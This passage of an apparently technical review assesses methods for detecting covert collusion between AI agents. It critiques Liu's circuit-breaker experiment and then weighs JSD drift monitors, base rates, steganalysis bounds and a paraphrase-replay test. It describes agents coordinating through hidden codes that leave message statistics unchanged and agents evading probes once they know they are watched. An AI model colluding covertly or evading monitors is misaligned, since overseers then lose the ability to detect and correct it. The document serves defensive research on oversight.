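The circuit breaker multiplies the base reset threshold by 1 − 0.5A, where A is the observers' accuracy, so the threshold is halved when the observers are always right. This is an odd choice for a system meant to promote transparency, since the more predictable the agents are, the lower the score needed to trigger a reset.

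| Setting | Penalty threshold | Reset threshold if observers are always right | Average score of a predictable, cooperating pair | Outcome Liu describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 | Collapse |
| Standard | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.2 | Frequent resets |
| Optimal | 12.0 | 9.0 | 8.2 | High reward and accuracy |

Under the strict and standard settings, the system punishes cooperation even when the observers can predict every action, so the fall in average reward to 5.512 under the strict setting is unsurprising. Two of the three settings treat the desired behaviour as collusion. This is a simpler explanation for what Liu calls the "razor-thin" boundary between safety and collapse than Liu's own interpretation, which is that oversight conflicts with performance.

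Even at the optimal setting, a predictable pair that earns 10 points on an even digit scores 10/1.1 = 9.09 for that round, slightly above the reset threshold of 9. Smoothing usually prevents one such round from triggering a reset, but a long run of even digits could bring an honest pair close to a reset or even trigger one.

The formula also gives isolated defections a high score. If one agent unexpectedly defects, the joint reward may be 4 and observer accuracy 0.003. That round's score is 4/0.103, or about 39, nearly five times the score for predictable cooperation. A collusion detector should not give a higher score when the agents fail to coordinate.

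### Statistics that do not agree

Liu reports a highly significant difference between the average rewards of the static monitor and the circuit breaker, with t = 4.2 and p < 0.001. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. With five seeds per condition and the stated standard deviations between seeds, the standard error is:

√((0.025² + 0.087²)/5) = 0.040

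The difference in average reward is 0.041, so t is about 1.0 and p is about 0.36. The difference is not significant.

Liu explains that the test used the standard deviation of rewards within circuit-breaker runs, 1.000, instead of the standard deviation between seeds. But a larger standard deviation makes t smaller, and with five seeds t would fall to about 0.09. Getting t = 4.2 from a difference of 0.041 and a standard deviation of 1 would take more than 10,000 independent circuit-breaker rounds, and the averages cover only 1,500.

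A second test has a similar problem. Liu compared the static monitor with no monitoring using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 0.2 points. The reported p-value of 0.41 means that the data could not rule it out. But the observed difference is only 0.03 points, with a standard error of about 0.027, so the margin is more than six standard errors from the observed difference. On these figures, the two conditions should easily pass as equivalent.

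The text also contradicts itself by saying in one place that the static monitor significantly reduced the reward, although the average reward was slightly higher with it than without monitoring. Liu also reports that periods of covert collusion were significantly shorter under the circuit breaker than under static monitoring (p < 0.001), but gives no durations. These periods depend on observer accuracy falling below 0.85, so averaging three observers instead of using one would also affect this comparison.

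### Symbols that always lead to cooperation

Liu analysed 214,298 samples to see what the symbols meant. The five sequences listed as most frequent always led to cooperation. Liu concludes that the circuit breaker forced the agents to abandon complex codes for simple, predictable signals.

The five sequences, [4, 5], [15, 2], [2, 22], [14, 23] and [10, 11], all begin with a number below 16. Under the fixed rule in Liu's 2025 preprint, with 32 symbols, a first number below 16 means cooperation. If the 2026 experiment kept this rule, these sequences would always mean that the agent sending them cooperated, with or without a circuit breaker. If the analysis used the other agent's action instead, the result would still be unsurprising, because both agents almost always cooperated.

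The 2025 agents, which had no monitor, also settled mostly on one cooperative sequence. To show that the circuit breaker simplified the code, Liu would need a similar analysis of the unmonitored runs, but the 2026 preprint doesn't include one.

The five sequences make up only 19% of the samples. Liu says that about 150,000 samples, or 70% of the total, belong to sequences that each account for less than 0.01% of use. According to Liu, these rare sequences are linked to actions much less consistently and could hide covert signals.

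These numbers can't be right if every sequence has two symbols. A sequence with a frequency below 0.01% can occur at most 21 times in 214,298 samples. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible two-symbol sequences, so even if all were that rare, they could account for at most 21,504 samples. Reaching 150,000 would take at least 7,143 different sequences.

Longer sequences would solve the problem, since there are 32,768 possible sequences of three symbols. The 2025 framework allows the sequence length to vary between experiments, but every example in both preprints has two symbols. The cutoff may also have a misplaced decimal point. If it were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, two-symbol sequences could easily account for 150,000 samples.

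It is also unclear where all the samples came from. Five runs of 1,500 rounds, with one sequence from each agent per round, would give 15,000 sequences, about a fourteenth of the number analysed. Liu may have processed several images per round or included runs with other settings. Either would affect the interpretation. For example, pooling runs that settled on different codes could make rare sequences seem more common and less consistent than they were in any single run.

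### Half the initial JSD may be too low

Even without these discrepancies, the rule for setting the JSD threshold would be a problem. It halves the initial JSD, which includes sampling noise as well as real change, so the threshold can fall below the null level.

Two adjacent windows of equal length fit into the first 50 rounds only if each is at most 25 rounds long. An agent that sends two symbols per round would send 50 symbols in a 25-round window. If it uses 32 different symbols equally often, the estimated JSD between the two windows averages 0.28 bits even when the symbol distribution doesn't change.

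The agents probably change little in the first 50 rounds, because Liu's learning rate of 0.0001 typically limits the change in each network weight to about 0.005 over 50 updates. If sampling noise accounts for nearly all of the initial JSD, the threshold will be about 0.14 bits, half the null level. If an agent then kept using all 32 symbols equally often, its JSD would stay above the threshold indefinitely, and the system would never classify its communication as stable. With accurate observers, the system would instead classify it as boundary oscillation, which Liu interprets as manipulation.

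More generally, the threshold is below the initial null level whenever real change contributes less to the initial JSD than sampling noise does.

Using fewer symbols would bring JSD below the threshold even if the agent's behaviour were no more stable, so a reading below the threshold may reflect only a smaller vocabulary. If the agent narrows its vocabulary to four equally common symbols, the null level drops to about 0.022 bits. If the agent then kept changing how often it used those symbols, a real change of 0.0174 bits would raise the average reading to only about 0.04 bits. That is well under the threshold of 0.14, so the monitor would still classify communication as stable.

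Liu reports that lowering the threshold from 50% to below 40% of the initial JSD made the system collapse, because it triggered too many resets. This doesn't follow from the rule as described, because JSD has to fall further to cross a lower threshold, so the closer examination of the score should start later. The result would make more sense if a high JSD triggered the resets, but the score formula has no term for that.

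### What the experiment shows about JSD

The preprint provides no evidence for or against JSD as a detector of drift or collusion. It doesn't report how often JSD rose when the agents changed their code, or how often it rose when they did not. It also has no independent measure of when the agents were colluding, since its definition of covert collusion relies on the same observer accuracy that triggers the system's interventions.

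An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what difference it makes, would normally help isolate the effect of JSD. Liu leaves ablations to future work and suggests removing individual interventions, but doesn't mention removing JSD. Going by the published score formula, removing JSD would not change any penalty or reset.

The existing runs could still provide a basic test. Each codebook reset is a deliberate change at a known time, so Liu could check whether JSD rises afterwards. A rise would not show that JSD can detect collusion, because the system also forces the agents to explore for 30 rounds after a reset, which directly changes their symbol frequencies. Liu could also estimate a rough false alarm rate from the unmonitored runs, using the rounds after the agents' symbol use had settled.

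A stronger test would use a task that requires the agents to communicate. The experimenter would train some pairs to switch to a known second code halfway through, while other pairs would keep the original code but receive a different mix of inputs. The experimenter could then measure how often JSD detects the switch, how long it takes compared with the observers, and how often it reacts when only the inputs change.

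## Whether a drift alarm is evidence of covert coordination

When a drift alarm sounds, an overseer may suspect that the agents have begun to coordinate through signals nobody else can read. Four premises connect the alarm to that conclusion:

1. Covert coordination changes the distribution that the monitor tracks.
2. The change is larger than sampling noise.
3. Innocent causes rarely produce a change as large.
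4. The agents have not adapted to the monitor.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the alarm is when covert coordination begins than when it doesn't:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | coordination begins) / P(alarm | it does not)

An alarm is weaker evidence of covert coordination if coordination barely affects the counts or the agents have learned to keep them steady, because the probability of an alarm given coordination, the numerator of the likelihood ratio, is then small. It is also weaker if innocent changes are common, because they make the denominator, the probability of an alarm without coordination, large.

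### Coordination that leaves the counts unchanged

A sender that puts a symbol to a new use will often send it more or less frequently than before. More generally, hiding more information in each message usually moves the messages further from the distribution they would have with no hidden content (Ghanem, 2026, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*).

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight language-model agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some committees, a hidden subset had private instructions to push the option that the evidence didn't support. A classifier using word and word-pair frequencies in the public messages caught 20% of these attempts before the vote, at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent committees. Collusion therefore left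 some trace in the word frequencies, but usually too little for this classifier to detect at that threshold. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of collusion, which a drift monitor doesn't have.

Coordination can also leave the messages unchanged. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) built such a case in a simulated market. One seller sent scripted remarks about the market, half starting with S and half with L. In some markets, a second seller had private instructions to hold its price after an S and lower it after an L, while in others it had no such instructions. The script was the same in both cases, so the JSD between the two message distributions is 0 bits.

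The second seller's behaviour did change. In a calibration check, it followed the letter in 35 of 36 hours. An overseer who compared pairs of first letter and price move could have detected this as mapping drift, but would have had to guess that the first letter mattered.

A drift monitor also needs a reference window from before the agents adopted a covert code. If they settled on the code before the reference window, both windows contain it, and the JSD between them is 0 apart from sampling noise. Suppose two agents adopt a code in window 50 and use it until window 1,000. A monitor that compares neighbouring windows can clearly detect the change only once, around window 50. A fixed reference from before window 50 would keep showing the difference until the overseer resets it.

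If agents adopt a covert code and later drop it, the JSD rises both times. Because JSD is symmetric, an alarm could mark the end of covert coordination as easily as the beginning. If the overseer's calibration runs already contained the code, the monitor won't flag it.

### Traces too weak to detect

Enough data will lift any fixed change above sampling noise, but coordination may need very little communication. In the environments that Ghanem proposes for testing, colluders need only one to three bits per round, for example to agree which supplier should win an auction. If the covert messages are rare, the JSD they cause can fall below the null level.

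Ghanem also gives an upper limit that applies to every detector working from the same record:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation

Total variation here is the distance between the distributions of the whole record with and without the code. It is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, total variation is at most 0.05, so any detector that uses this record and has a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of cases.

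A total of 0.005 nats over 500 independent messages is 0.00001 nats per message. The total grows with the record, so after 50,000 messages with the same trace per message it is 0.5 nats, and the limit on detection rises to 51%. Ghanem infers that detection is infeasible below some rate of hidden communication. This is right for a record of limited length, or for a code that leaves no trace, but a steady trace adds up as the record grows. A drift monitor, however, needs a long record from before the code as well as after it.

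### Innocent changes of the same size

In a deployed system with fixed weights and a steady workload, a large jump in the counts would be surprising. It is much less surprising in agents that are still learning, since Liu's 2025 agents quickly settled on one sequence and a lot of policy churn is normal. Healthy runs show how much change to expect, but a useful skill that none of those runs acquired would still look like an anomaly.

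New partners can shift the symbol counts even if no agent changes, just as a new mix of inputs can. Suppose one pair of agents uses symbol A much more than another pair. If the first pair starts sending a larger share of the messages, A might rise from 50% to 74% of the pooled log, which would give a JSD of 0.045 bits, far above the 5% cutoff for two symbols and windows of 500. Reassigning agents to partners with a different convention can also make them relearn their symbols, which adds mapping drift.

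An invented language can drift without any outside cause, because the reward often doesn't favour one word over another. Suppose A and C both mean "red box" and B means "blue box", with parcels split evenly between red and blue. The sender could go from using A for 90% of red-box parcels to using C for 90% of them. The JSD would be 0.27 bits, although neither the meanings nor the reward had changed. Language models trained first on human language and then on task reward alone can similarly move away from ordinary usage, which researchers call language drift.

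Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark in which some innocent agents resemble colluders. They used it to test their re-implementation of AcMAS, a published detector that flags an agent when its internal activations differ too much from the average for 100 normal messages. The test covered four groups.

| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that received the same instructions and refused | 85% |
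| Agents that coordinated privately for an honest purpose | 76% |
| Agents with no private instructions | 19% |

An alarm was 4.6 times as likely for a colluder as for an agent with no private instructions, but only 1.2 times as likely as for an honest coordinator. The detector mostly registered that an agent had received private instructions. The code for AcMAS hasn't been released, so the original might perform differently. AcMAS doesn't use JSD, but JSD between representations has the same weakness, since it measures how far an agent has moved from normal and not the reason for the move.

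Even trivial differences between agents can look like signs of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. It gave a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen uninstructed agent 88% of the time. When colluders were compared with agents that had refused to collude, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

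### Checking whether the environment has changed

An overseer can test one innocent explanation, that the environment has changed, with a second detector that responds to the environment. This detector shouldn't be another state-action JSD, because a change in the environment would produce a high value even without covert coordination. Ameur, Brik and Ksentini use the Jensen-Shannon distance between state-action distributions as a sign of such a change in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*.

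The agent divides radio capacity among three kinds of mobile network service. The drift index combines the distance with measures of network performance and of the agent's uncertainty. In simulation, the index had an accuracy of 0.91, a precision of 0.89 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of drift it detected). Adapted versions of three earlier detectors had accuracies of 0.70 to 0.81.

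A better control cancels out changes in the agent's own policy. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much reward a single comparison policy would earn, using two batches of episodes collected ten training iterations apart. The agent followed a different policy in each batch, so they weight each reward by the product, over the steps leading up to it, of:

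π_comparison(a | s) / π_agent(a | s)

For example, suppose going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing, and the comparison policy goes left 60% of the time. In the first batch, the agent goes left half the time, so each left turn gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the weighted average is 0.6. In the second batch, the agent goes left 80% of the time, so the weight drops to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average is still 0.6, although the agent's actual average reward rose from 0.5 to 0.8. If the environment had changed so that going left earned only half a point in the second batch, the weighted average would have fallen to 0.3.

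The detector tests the difference between the two estimates at the 5% level. It keeps a CUSUM total, adding 1 after each significant result and subtracting 1 after any other, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. Canonaco and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car in a valley by disturbing a velocity. In four settings with 50 runs each, it raised no false alarms and missed no changes. The average detection delay was 3.7 to 4.8 iterations of 100 episodes each. Zero false alarms in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% per run.

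This method has three limits as a control. It responds only to changes that affect reward, so it would miss an environment change that sent the agent to different states for the same reward. It also needs the two policies to be similar, so it would be least dependable after a sudden jump in policy, when an overseer would most want it. Canonaco and colleagues kept the policies close by cutting the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.00001 during monitoring. Finally, the weights correct for only one agent's policy. If its partner starts using a covert code that raises their joint reward, the detector would register that as a changed environment, so an alarm doesn't rule out covert coordination. Weighting by all the agents' policies together would fix this in principle, but the weights would vary more, making the estimates noisier.

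Other detectors assume that the policy stays fixed. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) compares an agent's route through a maze with the best route, using measures such as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Lee and Shim added random noise to the maze's transition probabilities and generated 1,000 episodes at each noise level. When the agent always took the best action, seven of the ten measures detected the smallest change and all ten detected the larger ones. No measure gave a false alarm when comparing two sets of episodes from an unchanged maze, but one comparison is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

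Fang and Zdun (2024), in *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process*, train a model to predict the agent's actions and treat a rise in prediction error as a sign of environment drift. They report that this method outperformed three baselines in four environments. An adapted version had an accuracy of only 0.72 in Ameur and colleagues' network task, although Ameur and colleagues may not have tuned it as well as Fang and Zdun would have.

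Retraining the agent would confound both methods, because a new policy also produces new routes and unexpected actions. An overseer can avoid this by saving a frozen copy of the whole team and running it in the current environment. If the frozen agents' behavior differs from that in their old logs by more than chance allows, the environment has changed. If they behave as before and the current agents don't, the agents have changed. Freezing the whole team matters because, as Lee and Shim point out, other agents' learning can look like a change of environment to any one agent. This comparison still wouldn't show whether the current agents had learned something covert or just something new.

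### How many alarms would be true

Suppose covert coordination begins in 1 window out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 90% of these onsets and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other windows. In 100,000 windows, there are 100 onsets, which produce 90 true alarms, and 99,900 other windows, which produce 999 false ones. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, mark the start of covert coordination.

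The alarm raises the probability of covert coordination from 0.1% to 8%. This large increase justifies a closer look, but 8% is far too low to justify an accusation.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also too low if it comes from a test calibrated only against sampling noise. Suppose that 5% of the windows without an onset contain an innocent change, such as a new partner, and that the monitor flags 90% of those too. They would add about 4,500 alarms per 100,000 windows, and the share of true alarms would fall to 1.6%. The table shows how this share depends on the assumptions, with one onset per 1,000 windows in every case.

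| Onsets detected | Alarms when nothing has changed | Windows with an innocent change | Alarms that mark a covert onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | None | 8.3% |
| 20% | 1% | None | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | None | 47% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 1.9% |

The 20% in the second row is the detection rate of Mohsin and Rahman's word-frequency classifier. The last row shows that a stricter test against noise hardly helps when innocent changes cause most of the alarms. Longer windows don't help much either, because they make small innocent changes easier to detect as well.

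Published precision figures can be misleading when drift is rare in practice. Ameur and colleagues' accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of their test cases contained drift, and that the index raised false alarms in about 11% of the others. If drift occurred in only one case in 1,000, the same detector's precision would drop from 0.89 to under 0.01.

### When the monitor affects training

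All these calculations assume that the agents haven't adapted to the monitor. This is reasonable if the monitor only writes to a log, the agents never see the log, and nobody uses it to decide how training proceeds, because low scores then give agents no advantage in training.

A monitor that feeds back into reward is different. Suppose the overseer subtracts a penalty in proportion to JSD:

training reward = task reward − λ × JSD

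With a JSD penalty, training favours anything that lowers JSD without reducing task reward too much. Agents might do that by abandoning a covert code, but they might also coordinate in a way that the counts don't reflect, or simply learn less. The penalty is the same in each case. A low JSD was already weak evidence that agents aren't coordinating covertly, and this training makes it weaker, which is a general problem with using a measurement as a target. Liu's circuit breaker also feeds back into reward, though its published formula doesn't use JSD.

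A monitor that only logs JSD can still affect training indirectly. If a team discards every run that sets off an alarm, or adjusts the training settings until the alarms stop, it selects for agents that don't trigger the monitor, even though the reward never includes JSD.

Language-model agents that know about a monitor may adapt to it without further training. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Das and colleagues, who told colluding agents that a probe was reading their activations. The probe then caught fewer of them at the same threshold, although it ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before. False alarm and detection rates measured on unsuspecting agents may therefore not hold for agents that expect monitoring.

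One precaution is to keep another measure out of both training and model selection. If the penalised JSD falls but this measure doesn't, the agents have probably adapted to the penalty without changing the behaviour it targets.

### Dependence across runs

Direct tests of coordination check whether one agent's signals are related to something else, such as an outcome or another agent's response. Ghanem's detector, described in a paper submitted for publication in August 2026, is for an overseer who can see messages, tool calls and timing, but not the agents' internal activations or private prompts. The operator of a marketplace where different companies' agents trade would be in this position.

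The detector combines five kinds of evidence. It estimates the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as which supplier wins, over repeated runs. It checks whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the results. It measures how far word frequencies diverge from an innocent model. It also looks for patterns in timing and in tool calls. A classifier turns these features into a single score, and the threshold is chosen so that only 1% or 0.1% of collusion-free control episodes score above it.

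The divergence feature serves much the same purpose as JSD, while the mutual information could reveal a code that doesn't change word frequencies. However, Ghanem assumes that this mutual information is close to zero without collusion, which can't be right in an auction because honest bids also help determine the winner. The shuffling test has a similar problem, because honest suppliers with different costs aren't interchangeable. Calibration on control episodes can correct for both problems if the controls contain the same honest differences. Calibration requires at least 99 control episodes for a 1% false alarm rate and 999 for 0.1%. The controls also need to resemble the later episodes. Mohsin and Rahman found that a similar guarantee no longer held for their own monitor when the wording of the prompts changed.

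The detector has no measured error rates. Ghanem labels every number in the results tables an illustrative placeholder, including a near-perfect score against known codes and a decline against an adversary that revises its code. Because these numbers only illustrate what the experiment might find, they can't support any claim about how well the method works.

### Whether the partner responds more than an outsider

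Some changes leave no trace in passively collected data, so collecting more of it does not reveal them. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) makes this argument about hidden changes in an environment and concludes that a detector has to intervene. Denamganaï's test, from October 2026, intervenes on the messages between agents.

The idea is that if a message contains a code in its wording, rewording it should change how the intended partner acts, but not how an outsider acts. The test works on logged runs:

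1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the speaker's message.
2. Paraphrase the message, keeping its meaning.
3. Replay both versions to a copy of the partner several times, and record whether it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
4. Measure the total variation between the two sets of actions, and subtract the amount expected from chance.
5. Do the same with an outsider, which is the same model in the same role but without the partner's private instructions and notes.
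6. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

Each simulated market had three sellers and three buyers and lasted ten hours. Denamganaï ran ten markets for each of five conditions. The replays covered 40 hours per condition, except in the condition that combined the code with a stated intention, where they covered 40 hours for each half.

| Market | Partner's response minus outsider's (95% interval) |
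|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) |
| Joint reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) |
| Covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) |
| Code that agrees with a stated intention | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) |
| Code that contradicts a stated intention | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Monitors that used only the messages did not achieve this clear separation. A language model shown only the speaker's messages answered "no collusion" in all 50 markets. When it was shown every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion but only six of the ten with the covert code alone.

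These results are for groups of markets, so they don't give the false alarm or detection rate for a single market, which an overseer would need for the base-rate calculation. The experiment also used one model, a scripted speaker, a code that the researcher supplied, and colluders that didn't know about the test. The test can't detect a code carried by the choice of what to say, because paraphrasing preserves that choice. It also can't detect collusion that works through shared incentives without a code, and it might flag a harmless private shorthand.

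The method would be hard to transfer to agents that invent their own symbols. An overseer can't paraphrase symbol 7 without knowing what it means. The overseer could replace it with another symbol, but even an ordinary pair would show a large gap, because the partner has learned the language and the outsider hasn't. In the parcel game, the receiver's choice of box depends entirely on the symbol, unlike a newcomer's. To be useful, the outsider would need to have learned the same public language without ever training with that partner.

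### JSD as a first screen

JSD gives less direct evidence than either method but takes much less work. It needs only counts from two periods, so nobody has to decode the symbols, read the agents' activations or replay their decisions. Denamganaï's test required about 46 model replies for each hour of trading examined in the later markets.

In the first base-rate example, running the more demanding test only on windows with a JSD alarm would reduce the number tested from 100,000 to 1,089. Suppose that test caught 90% of covert onsets and flagged 1% of innocent windows, and that its errors were independent of the JSD monitor's. The probability of covert coordination in a window flagged by both would be about 89%, or about 60% if 5% of all windows contained innocent changes.

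The errors of JSD and AcMAS may well be related. AcMAS flagged most honest coordinators, so if honest coordination set off a JSD alarm, AcMAS would usually repeat the mistake. The second test needs to measure something that honest coordination wouldn't change, such as whether a partner reacts to wording that means nothing to an outsider.

A JSD screen also misses anything that doesn't change the counts, so some of the tests should use windows chosen at random, regardless of their JSD.
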